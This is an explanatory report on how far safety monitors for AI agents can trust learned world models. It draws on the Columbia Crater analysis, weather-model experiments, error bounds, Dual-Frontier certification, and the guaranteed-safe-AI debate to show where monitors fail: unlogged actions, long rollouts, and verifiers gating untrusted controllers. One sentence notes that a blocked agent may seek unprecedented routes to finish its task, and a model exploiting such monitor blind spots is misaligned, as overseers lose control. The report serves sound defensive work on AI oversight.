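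The foam that hit *Columbia* measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, but it exceeded only one of Crater's stated input limits. Its diameter was 6 inches, against a maximum of 2, while its density, velocity and ratio of length to diameter were within their limits. If those other inputs stay fixed, including the ratio, Crater's equation makes depth proportional to diameter, so the predicted depth triples between 2 and 6 inches. The tests could not show whether real tiles behave that way.

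Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe underneath. The engineers discounted the result. Crater had overestimated the depth of holes in the tests with small pieces, so they regarded it as conservative. They also knew that the equation ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They judged that the real damage would be less severe and assumed that the foam had not penetrated the shuttle's skin.

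The dense layer was a fair reason to think the predicted depth was too great, although it did not show by how much. The tests were a much weaker reason. The bias they showed was measured on 3-cubic-inch pieces, and applying it to a piece 400 times larger required the same extrapolation that had made the prediction doubtful. The small tests therefore supported a correction no better than they supported the prediction itself.

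According to the Board's findings, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the physical cause of the loss was a breach in the leading edge of the left wing, which has carbon panels instead of tiles. The analysts had a separate algorithm for these panels, calibrated in 1984 with ice projectiles less than an inch across. It predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate them. Only one of the impact scenarios had the foam hitting the leading edge, and its angle was 21 degrees. The analysts concluded that even this strike would not penetrate, because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody ran another analysis of the panels, and the managers never received a full account of the assumptions.

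Crater and the ice-based algorithm both pointed to serious damage, but the engineers reasoned their way to a reassuring conclusion. A model can be wrong in either direction outside its domain, and tests inside the domain do not show which. Crater may well have exaggerated the damage to the tiles, while the ice-based algorithm came closer to the truth than the analysts' correction to it. An out-of-domain result leaves the question open, whether the result is alarming or comforting, and the sensible response is to get evidence of another kind. Some of the engineers tried to do so by asking for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them.

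A company could repeat the mistake with its office monitor. After months of false alarms on text reports, staff think the monitor is over-cautious. When it flags a spreadsheet, they override it, even though they have only seen it be over-cautious on text.

### A weather model without the strongest storms

Crater was a short formula checked against a handful of tests. A learned model draws on a far larger record, and perhaps it can learn enough from weak events to predict strong ones. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by withholding strong events from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts the weather as a rollout of six-hour steps.

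The researchers prepared five versions of the weather record for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, 25 in all. From one version they removed storms of roughly Category 3 to 5 by dropping every sample in which tropical sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), since low pressure marks a strong cyclone. This removed a quarter of the data. To check whether the amount of data mattered, they removed a quarter of another version at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested all the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

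| Training record | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter missing, strong storms kept | About as good as with the complete record |
| No strong storms anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | Some skill there, and on 3 of 13 storms similar to the complete record |
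| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Some skill there |

The networks trained without strong storms did not extrapolate from weaker ones. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3 at most. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken back towards the range in that data. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. A monitor with this error would miss harm, which is the opposite of the error that the engineers suspected in Crater.

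Learning carried over reasonably well between oceans. A network trained without strong Atlantic storms could learn something about them from Pacific storms, because the same physical process drives both. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although the training data had plenty of them with equally low pressures. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones run on the heat that moist air releases as it rises. The global training data therefore covered the pressures of a Category 5 cyclone but lacked the mechanism that drives such a cyclone.

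Ordinary scores did not reveal the failure. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, and the networks trained without strong storms also matched the others on cyclone paths and on Category 1 and 2 storms. A tester who relied on an average score, with no Category 5 storms in the test set, would have accepted every version. The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme event. Sun and colleagues expect the result to extend to other AI weather models, but this still needs testing.

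### Actions that nobody logged

FourCastNet forecasts weather, which nobody chooses, but a monitor's world model has to predict what follows from an action. The monitor's model often learns from logs of what people or agents did, so it has data only for the pairs of situation and action that occurred. It still produces forecasts for other pairs, but no direct evidence supports them. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. Monitors are particularly exposed to it because they exist to catch unusual actions. Blocking an action can make this problem worse, because the agent then looks for another way to finish its task and may propose something that no employee has ever done.

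Suppose a log records 10,000 publishing actions by staff, none of which leaked private data. The formula used earlier for test drafts, (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, also gives the highest leak rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence after n actions without a leak.

| Action | Times in the log | Leaks | Highest plausible leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a text report | 9,990 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Publish a spreadsheet | 10 | 0 | 26% |
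| Open a private folder to the public | 0 | None possible | 100% |

A world model that forecast every text report correctly and every spreadsheet wrongly would still be correct on 99.9% of this log. If an agent then proposed spreadsheets one time in five, the model would be wrong on 20% of the agent's proposals.

The bounds in the table treat each kind of action separately. A neural network generalizes across similar actions, so its forecast for a spreadsheet will rest mostly on text reports. That may work well, but it assumes that spreadsheets and text reports behave alike, an assumption that needs defending. Even the ten clean spreadsheets may be misleading, because the employees who published them may have deleted the hidden columns by hand, a step that the log does not record and that an agent may skip. More generally, Ma and colleagues note that observational data contain outcomes only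 for the actions somebody took, so claims about the alternatives need explicit causal assumptions.

In the extreme case, the log contains only one action for each situation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that a model can then ignore actions and still fit the log equally well. Let f(x, a) be any model's forecast for action a in situation x, and let π(x) be the one action that the log contains for x. Then h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the proposed action but fits the log exactly as well as f does. The proof does not show that a trained network ends up like h. The network may still learn something from related situations about actions missing from the log.

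Xu and colleagues also ran experiments in which they altered the movements in successful robot demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and executed the altered versions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released world model gave the failing actions an average value of 0.601 and the successful originals 0.603. It rated 79% of the failures above 0.5, as if they would succeed. On a physical arm, a model adapted to the scene using only successful demonstrations predicted a success-like future for 65 of 71 failures. That count comes from an automatic measure, which found more successes than human raters did in a smaller comparison. *MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the world model generates a video of a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training data in which most attempts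 succeeded.

When Xu and colleagues added the altered movements and their real outcomes to the training data, the share of failures rated as successes fell from 80% to an average of 38% over four training runs. In a separate comparison, the model separated good actions from bad far better after training on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations than after training on 140 failures from the robot's own attempts, although the two sets also contained different kinds of failure. But on another set of tasks, for which the researchers had added no altered movements, the model still separated success from failure no better than chance. For the office, this suggests that publishing the same report twice on the copy of the site, once with a hidden column and once without, would help much more than adding another thousand routine reports from the log.

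### Whether large models need a declared domain

A developer who builds monitors from large language models might object that only small, narrow models have these problems. The developer could argue that much of the internet is in a large model's training data, including many examples of hidden columns and leaked spreadsheets, so the model generalises and writing down a domain for it is a formality.

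Recent results give the objection some weight. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI weather models with the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations run from slightly different starting points. One AI model, FGN, forecast a cyclone's position better than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. Two AI models also forecast Dubai's record rain well five days ahead. Li and colleagues trained a world model for software agents on the behaviour of GPT-4o and let seven different agents plan inside it. In a simulated household, the agents' plans succeeded in the true environment 96% as often as when the agents acted there directly, but in an online shop they succeeded only 67% as often. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a robot world model that was fine-tuned only on successful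 demonstrations but still produced realistic failures, such as missed grasps.

The Dubai forecasts are the most instructive because Sun and colleagues investigated where the AI model GraphCast got its skill. In its training data, the area never had more than 33 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The storm brought 60 millimetres, and GraphCast forecast over 50. The researchers then fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data, in which they capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres and left Dubai's own data unchanged. The forecast fell to just above 30 millimetres, while the predicted winds and the global scores hardly changed. GraphCast had learned about heavy rain from other regions, which the researchers call translocation, and they found no evidence that it had extrapolated from Dubai's lighter rain. It was also unreliable near the extremes of its training data. A storm in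 Florida brought 90 millimetres and GraphCast forecast about 60, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126.

Cyclone forecasts fit the same pattern. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, and AI models now lead in predicting it. But Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN still underestimates peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports a system, trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data, that predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that poor coverage in the training data is the main cause of errors in world models generally, and that bigger networks are not the remedy. Their own model had 350 million parameters, so their experiments cannot show what a far larger one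 would do.

The agent and robot results don't close the gap either. The seven agents were all trying to complete the same household and shopping tasks, so their actions probably resembled the logged ones more than a dangerous action would. A monitor also needs a world model to predict which particular actions will fail, and that is harder than producing realistic failures such as the missed grasps.

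A large model's domain may be much wider than what one company's logs cover. A language model has probably read about hidden columns in thousands of other offices, and that knowledge may carry over, as knowledge of Pacific storms did to the Atlantic. But it cannot have read about how this company's publishing tool has behaved since last month's update. The company usually cannot inspect the training data, so it does not know where the model's domain ends.

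Oefinger and colleagues propose that developers declare the domain of a learned simulator and make it refuse inputs from outside that domain, which requires detecting unfamiliar inputs automatically. They also call the gap between a generative world model and reality immeasurable because no recording exists of the futures it generates, but this is too strong for an office, where testers can carry out many of the proposed actions on a copy of the site and observe the results. The company can therefore declare a domain without inspecting the model's internals. It can extend its acceptance statement for the monitor to list the permitted destinations and actions, with the number of trials behind each. It would then treat a "safe" verdict on a spreadsheet, which has no trials behind it, as if the monitor had given no verdict.

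## Mathematical bounds and proofs that depend on the model

A world model makes errors even inside its declared domain. If testers can bound the error in each predicted step, they can calculate how far the monitor's risk score could be from the true risk. This calculated bound depends strongly on the length of the rollout.

### From an error in one step to a wrong verdict

A forecast made of probabilities is seldom simply right or wrong, so its error needs a measure of its own. A common choice is the total variation distance. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same outcomes, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event B. It also equals half the sum of the gaps for the separate outcomes s:

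TV(P, Q) = max |P(B) − Q(B)| = ½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose the office agent is about to publish a draft.

| Outcome | World model's probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| A clean page | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| A page that shows a hidden column | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The publishing tool fails | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The gaps are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so the distance is 0.05. The model's probability for any event the company worries about is within 0.05 of the true probability.

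Let e be an upper bound on this distance for every state and action the agent can reach. For a monitor that predicts H steps ahead, we need to know how much a distance of up to e can distort its estimate of the chance of harm within those H steps.

The proof starts from the overlap between the forecast and the truth. For each outcome, take the smaller of the two probabilities, and add these up. In the table the sum is 0.85 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.95, which is 1 minus the distance. Because of this overlap, a mathematician can imagine the real office and the simulated one running side by side, with their random events linked so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. The link, which mathematicians call a coupling, leaves each office's own probabilities unchanged. As long as the two offices have matched so far, the agent faces the same situation in both and acts in the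 same way, so the next step matches with probability at least 1 − e as well. After H steps, the two histories are identical with probability at least (1 − e)^H. Identical histories either both contain harm or both do not, so the two probabilities of harm can differ only by as much as the chance that the histories diverged:

|P(harm) − P̂(harm)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) derived this rate of decay for the overlap between predicted and true states. Their ε_T is twice the total variation distance, so e here is ε_T/2. Earlier proofs added up the errors from each step, and over a long rollout that sum can exceed 1, the maximum possible probability. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) couple whole histories instead of single states. A monitor needs that version because it must catch a leak at step three even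 if the page is clean again by step ten.

The table gives the largest possible error in the predicted probability of harm.

| Error per step, e | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

With e = 0.01, when the predicted risk is 1%, the true risk may be nearly 11% over 10 steps and about 40% over 50. If the company tolerates a 5% risk over 10 steps, this bound does not justify passing any action, even one with a predicted risk of zero. To keep the error below one percentage point over 50 steps, e would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

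Better algebra can't tighten the bound, because the error equals the bound in a simple case. Suppose the world model predicts that the publishing tool never leaks, while the real tool leaks in 1% of publications. After 50 publications, the predicted chance of a leak is zero and the true chance is 39%. Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example to prove that their own bound on the predicted value of a course of action is as tight as possible. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that improvements must come from how developers train the model. A company can also lower the bound by shortening the rollout.

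The bound is a worst case, and the true risk may be close to the predicted risk or below it. The bound also covers only errors in the dynamics. If the monitor has read two pages of a nine-page draft, or if the privacy rules omit job titles, the score can be badly wrong even when e = 0.

In practice, e is hard to find because the limit has to hold in every situation the agent can reach, and a test score is an average. Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker bound that uses averages. The chance of divergence is at most the sum of the average errors at each step, if the averages are taken over situations the agent actually encounters. The fine-tuned world models of Li and colleagues, described earlier, failed to match the exact next state 1.4% of the time in SciWorld and 21% of the time in WebShop. If those rates held along an agent's path, the ten-step bounds would be 0.14 and 2.1. The second bound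 is useless because no probability can be off by more than 1.

Exact matching counts even harmless differences in wording as errors. The company could instead compare coarser descriptions, such as which columns a page shows and who can open it, and would probably get a much smaller e. But then e must also cover cases in which two drafts fit the same description and behave differently. If the description leaves out hidden columns, e would miss some of these cases. An average measured with one agent also doesn't show how large the error would be for a new agent that takes actions nobody tried in the tests.

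### Comparing the error with what is at stake

Total variation distance counts every error, and many errors have no effect on a decision. Zhu and colleagues prove this with two small examples.

In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first succeeds 50% of the time, as the world model predicts. The second succeeds 49% of the time, but the model predicts 51%. This error of only 0.02 makes the worse action look better, and any error above zero can cause the same reversal. In the other example, the model is always wrong about a feature of the next state that doesn't affect the reward, such as a font. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but the model still gives the correct value for every course of action.

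Dual-Frontier therefore judges one proposed use of the model at a time. It compares a candidate behaviour with a reference behaviour, which for the office could be publishing a draft immediately and holding it for a person. Let S be the candidate's predicted advantage, ξ the possible error from running a limited number of simulated rollouts, and B a bound on the error that the world model itself introduces into the comparison. The agent adopts the candidate only if

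S − B − ξ > 0.

Say the simulated advantage S is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rollout error ξ is 0.01. If B is 0.03, a margin of 0.01 remains and the agent may publish. If B is 0.06, the agent holds the draft, and testers try the action on the copy of the site to reduce B. Rejection means the evidence is too weak, and the candidate may still be the better choice. If S is no larger than ξ, the rollouts don't establish even a simulated advantage, and the method defers the question.

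B can come from repeated trials of the environment or from a conformal threshold set on past decisions. A 5% guarantee from the threshold limits bad acceptances to 5% of all requests, including those the rule rejects. If the rule accepts one request in ten, half of the acceptances could be bad.

The rule is also difficult to use for safety because it compares average returns. A behaviour that saves staff an hour on 99 drafts and exposes one employee's illness on the hundredth could have the better average. A company would have to penalise the exposure heavily enough in the reward, or apply the rule only to the probability of harm.

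### Failures that a log cannot explain

When an agent guided by a world model does badly, its developers want to know whether to repair the model or the way the agent makes decisions. Zhu and colleagues prove that developers cannot always determine this from a log of the agent's behaviour, however long the log is.

In their example, an agent has three possible actions, and its world model predicts that all of them will fail. Its planner considers only the first two and chooses the first if they tie. So the agent always takes the first action, which always fails, as the model predicted. In reality, the third action always works, and the second works with some unknown probability.

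If the second action would always have worked, the loss is due to the model's error, because a correct forecast would have led the planner to choose that action. If it would never have worked, the loss is due to the planner's failure to choose the third action. The log is the same in both cases, so any estimate of the planner's share of the loss can be wrong by at least half the total loss, even with an infinite log. Trying the second action would show which case holds.

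One experiment used 400 pairs of small artificial worlds, and the worlds in each pair differed only in an action that nobody had tried. Attribution from the log alone was correct 50.25% of the time. Testing that action raised this to 100%.

When a monitor blocks an action, the log has no outcome to record for it. If the agent then fails its task, staff can't tell from the log whether the monitor's forecast was wrong or the agent should have found a better plan. Actions that the monitor allowed are easier to diagnose because, if the monitor stored its forecast, staff can compare it with the page that appeared.

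### The cost of certifying a model

Zhu and colleagues also calculate how much real evidence would be enough to certify a model. They assume a fixed task with a limited number of states, known rewards, and testers who can put the environment into any state and try any action there. The number of trials for each pair of state and action has to satisfy

n > (2 / s²) × [D ln 2 + ln(4m / α)]

where D is the number of states, m is the number of state-action pairs, α is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong, and s is a margin. The first term in the brackets is there because total variation distance covers every possible set of next states, and D states form 2^D sets.

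For 16 states, 4 actions, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, m = 64. The formula then gives 200 × (11.09 + 8.54), or about 3,900 trials for each of the 64 pairs and roughly 250,000 in total.

The margin is the predicted advantage minus the most that the model's true error could account for. Its unit is R × H(H − 1), where R is the largest reward in one step and H is the horizon in steps. The unit grows with roughly the square of the horizon because an early error can spoil all the later rewards. Over four steps, a margin of 0.1 is an advantage of 1.2R, which is 30% of the most the agent could earn. For an advantage of 10% of that maximum, the requirement rises to about 35,000 trials per pair.

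This method requires far too many trials to be practical for an office. The ten yes-or-no document features considered earlier alone produce 1,024 states. With four actions and the original margin of 0.1, the formula requires about 144,000 trials of each state-action pair, or about 590 million in total.

If the company has only one decision to make, it can skip the world model and try both behaviours in the real environment. Another of the paper's formulas implies that about 600 pairs of trials would certify an observed gain of 10% of the maximum return, regardless of the number of states. Certifying the model becomes worthwhile when many decisions can share the evidence. In an experiment with eight state-action pairs and 200 later comparisons, one shared set of 664 trials replaced 350,400 trials in separate tests.

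Shared evidence holds only while the environment stays the same. But if an update changes the publishing tool's behaviour by at most a known amount, testers can add that amount to the error bound. If nobody knows how much the behaviour has changed, they have to start testing again.

Zhu and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of trials at least proportional to 1/γ², where γ is the difference in success probability that the method has to detect. Halving the difference quadruples this minimum, so a monitor that has to distinguish two nearly equal options will always take many trials to certify.

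The controlled results agree with the theory. In artificial worlds with 16 states, 4 actions and horizons of up to 12 steps, an agent that accepted every predicted improvement did harm in 5.10% of 11,520 requests, compared with 0.30% under the Dual-Frontier rule. With little evidence, the strict certificate sometimes accepted nothing.

The researchers then tried a looser version on language-model agents that call software tools. A separate world model suggested a revision of each tool call and predicted its consequences, and the researchers compared different rules for accepting the revision. The table gives average success across three benchmarks.

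| Rule | Agent based on Llama-3.1-8B | Agent based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the world model | 63% | 74% |
| Accept every revision | 51% | 51% |
| Best competing rule | 80% | 81% |
| Dual-Frontier | 92% | 92% |

Both agents did worse when they always followed the world model than when they ignored it, but the same suggestions were very useful once a rule had filtered them. The comparison somewhat favours Dual-Frontier, because the researchers set its error bound using the correct answers to a fifth of each benchmark, and the competing rules didn't use those answers. This version also lacks the kind of certificate that the 64-pair example would provide. The results are good evidence for weighing predicted benefit against likely model error, but they don't prove anything about the next tool call.

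### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a much larger role for proof. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a very capable AI system, since testers may miss a failure and conditions change after the tests. The systems they propose combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or uses that model to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI's output reaches the outside world only after the verifier has approved it.

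The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself, which can be an opaque network as long as the verifier can check its plan. The proposal relies instead on the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. This report adds the office examples.

| Level | World model | Possible equivalent in the office |
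|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | A classifier that outputs only "allow" or "block" |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that describes the page it expects |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people can test against models they wrote themselves | Several candidate accounts of how the tool converts files, each with a probability |
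| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A conversion table that the tool's engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of the server built up from the physics of its circuits |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the agent's program contains no way to publish |

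Most of the monitors described so far are at level 0 or 1. One system can combine levels, with a strict model of its own hardware and a weaker one of the people around it.

People are the hardest part to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list things a person might do, without probabilities, instead of predicting behavior precisely. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every item on the list. A model over-approximates the world if it allows everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. A proof about such a model also holds in reality, because whatever really happens is one of the cases the proof covers.

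For example, a company that doesn't know whether the publishing tool keeps hidden columns can still get a usable check by writing a model that allows both possibilities. A draft with staff numbers in a hidden column then fails the check, whatever the tool actually does, while a draft without hidden columns may pass.

A set that leaves out something real makes the proof unsound. Dalrymple and colleagues address the remaining error in a footnote. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. Then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is the earlier bound with a predicted risk of zero. If ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, even a flawless proof guarantees only a 37% chance of safety, though the true chance may be much higher. Guaranteeing 99% over the same period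 would require an error of about 1 in 100,000 per step, and that doesn't account for possible mistakes in the argument as a whole.

A smaller project, *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng et al., 2025), uses a neural network as the world model to verify a controller that acts on camera images. Verification requires a prediction of what the camera would show in each state, so the network turns each state into exactly one image. Image generators usually also take random numbers as input, and a verifier would have to account for every possible value, which makes its results looser. With one image per state, the verifier can calculate a tighter set of positions that the simulated system could reach and check whether any of them is unsafe.

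The proof covers generated images, which differ slightly from those the real camera will produce. Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound how far the real system's path strays from the simulated one. The guarantee for the real system is therefore partly statistical, and it depends on later runs resembling those in the tests.

### Can anyone build a sound model of an open environment?

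Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can supply a world model accurate enough to make the proofs useful, though they mostly accept that the proofs would be valid. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the fullest written case for this view. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with one, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. He notes that engineers had proofs about the Perseverance lander's software, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop its computer.

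Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Some proposals would need a proof about the biological effects of a molecule. Biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does, and Hatfield-Dodds describes the modelling task as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann's main point is that a model must be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature or having complete data on the starting conditions. Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, a verifier could check that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human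 cell, without simulating a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the larger defence system built on it is beyond current capabilities.

This reply answers the demand for complete knowledge, but it doesn't show that the resulting models will be useful. A model that treats every outcome as possible is sound, but a verifier that uses it will reject every plan. In the office example, a sound model of readers would have to allow for the colleague who remembers which accountant was away in March. The monitor would then reject a table of absences by job title and month, along with most other reports that anyone would want to read. If the company removes that colleague from the model, the monitor will pass more reports but lose its guarantee.

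Ammann also points out that a model can leave out most of the detail in the world. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber, the hardest part to simulate. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating every beginner but no advanced players. This is a good argument for using simple simulations, but it gives little support for basing proofs on them because, as Ammann acknowledges, the simulation had no certified limit on its error.

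Dalrymple and colleagues give a different answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This gives some reason to doubt the claim that nobody could ever build one. But a verifier needs a model that is sound for every plan the AI might propose, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works. The people checking a hostile AI also can't use the model inside it.

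They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this explicitness is an advantage over a monitor that outputs a single word. An engineer who reads "the tool drops comments" in a conversion table can test that claim. The benefit shrinks as the model grows, since nobody will check a list of a million assumptions.

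Critics also say that guarantees will hold only for short periods. The defenders' best reply is that short periods can be enough. Ammann describes a design in which a capable but untrusted controller runs alongside a simple backup. The verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the backup could still bring the system to safety, not that the capable controller will be safe forever. It repeats this check as the system runs. With e = 0.01, the largest error is 0.02 over two steps, compared with 0.39 over 50. Run-time checks on the model's assumptions can also trigger the backup.

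The design works only where recovery is possible. A drone can usually stop and hover, and the office agent can withdraw a report from an internal site before outsiders see it. Once a stranger has copied a public page, no backup controller can retrieve the copy. The company could use the design for every step before publication but would need some other justification for publishing.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ammann says the approach suits fields with solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids, but fits poorly where the outcome depends on the actions of individual people. Ammann also doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. The evidence so far supports the critics on open environments, where nobody has produced a model that is both sound and useful. Their case against proofs for well-defined software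 is weaker.

An office monitor has to make judgements about both people and software. There is no prospect of a proof about whether readers could identify someone from a table, because that depends on people. But engineers could write a small program that removes every column not on an approved list, and prove that it does so for every file in a given format. There would then be no hidden columns, so the world model would not have to predict what the publishing tool does with them. A proof like this makes the monitor safer by reducing the number of things it has to predict.

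### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, set out to show that frontier AI could have economic impact in business-critical and safety-critical fields, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. Technical Area 1 of the programme develops the tools for writing models and proofs. Technical Area 2 was to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the method needs.

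ARIA cancelled the second phase of that machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. In November 2025 it explained that progress in frontier models had made a dedicated team much less valuable, because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without one (ARIA, 2025). It put its effort into a more ambitious version of the tools instead.

Dalrymple has since handed the programme to Ammann. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. The agency is also putting £22 million into eight new projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. According to ARIA, their targets range from containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. An open call continues with quarterly reviews, but ARIA expects to fund only a small number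 of projects through it.

These choices fit the narrower reading of guaranteed safe AI. A chip or an operating system has a designer, a specification and a limited set of inputs, so engineers can write a sound model of much of what it does. If the projects succeed, a company could buy a publishing tool with a proof of how it treats hidden columns, or a container that provably keeps an agent away from the public site. The projects will provide little evidence about models of the people who read what the agent publishes. Better theorem provers won't fill that gap, because a prover can show what follows from a model but can't check whether the model describes the office accurately.

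## Tests that compare predictions with real outcomes

To check whether a world model describes the office accurately, someone has to carry out actions and compare the results with the model's forecasts. The staff who published 200 dummy reports to a copy of the site did this. The choices testers make before they publish anything mostly determine how strongly such a test supports a later "safe" verdict.

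### Designing the test

The testers should compare the prediction with the real outcome on the facts that decide the verdict. For the sickness report, those facts are which personal details a reader can obtain from the published page and who can open the page.

Testers also need real outcomes for the drafts that the monitor blocks. The log doesn't contain these outcomes, but testers can get them by publishing the drafts on a copy of the site. They should save each forecast before publishing the draft, and start the publishing tool from the same state that the monitor saw.

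Harmful drafts are rare, so testers have to write most of them. If one draft in 1,000 is harmful, staff would have to go through about 300,000 drafts to find 300 harmful ones. The invented drafts should cover every known way of leaking data, such as visible columns, hidden columns, comments, tracked changes, file properties and job titles that give information away. If 300 drafts are split evenly among those six kinds, a miss rate of up to 5.8% is still plausible for each kind, even after a perfect score. Overall accuracy also means little, because the testers chose the mixture of drafts. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, recommends reporting misses and false alarms separately, each with the number of cases behind it.

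The test has to run as long as the harm can take to appear. If the site emails new reports to subscribers at midnight, a tester who closes the browser once the page has loaded will miss those emails. If the monitor forecasts several steps ahead, the test should cover all of those steps.

The company sets the pass mark before it sees the results. Suppose it will accept the monitor only if it misses none of 299 harmful drafts. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% then has a 5% chance of acceptance. Keeping that chance at 5% takes 473 drafts if the plan allows one miss, and 628 if it allows two. But if the company plans for 299 drafts and decides to continue to 473 after seeing one miss, the same monitor's chance of acceptance rises to 7.6%. It rises further if the company keeps extending the test after each miss.

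Testers also need a way to decide whether the forecast and the outcome agree. A script can compare column headings, but a person or a language model has to decide whether the phrase "the only welder in the Leeds office" identifies an employee. An inaccurate judge can make a bad world model look good, so testers should first test the judge on cases with known answers.

### A ladder of evidence for generated worlds

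Developers of robots and self-driving cars face the same design problem when they test a policy, the program that chooses the machine's actions, inside a video-generating world model. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that such a model must satisfy before its results count as evidence. Each level requires satisfying the levels below it. The office equivalents in the table are illustrations.

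| Level | Evidence required | What a verdict then supports | Office equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays stable | Nothing | The forecast reads like a description of a real web page |
| L1, action-robust | Different commands produce correspondingly different videos | Nothing yet, although the model does respond to actions | The forecast changes when the destination changes from the public site to a private folder |
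| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match real behaviour within declared conditions and a declared horizon, and the model refuses inputs from outside | A valid verdict inside those limits | Forecasts match real pages for text reports, and the monitor refuses spreadsheets |
| L3, failure-attributable | Known signs of failure outside the limits, and a way to tell the simulator's faults from the policy's | The same as L2, but failures outside the limits become visible | After a leak, staff can tell whether the forecast or the agent was at fault |
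| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes inside the limits | Use as assurance evidence inside the limits | Drafts that the monitor calls safe turn out harmless on the copy of the site |

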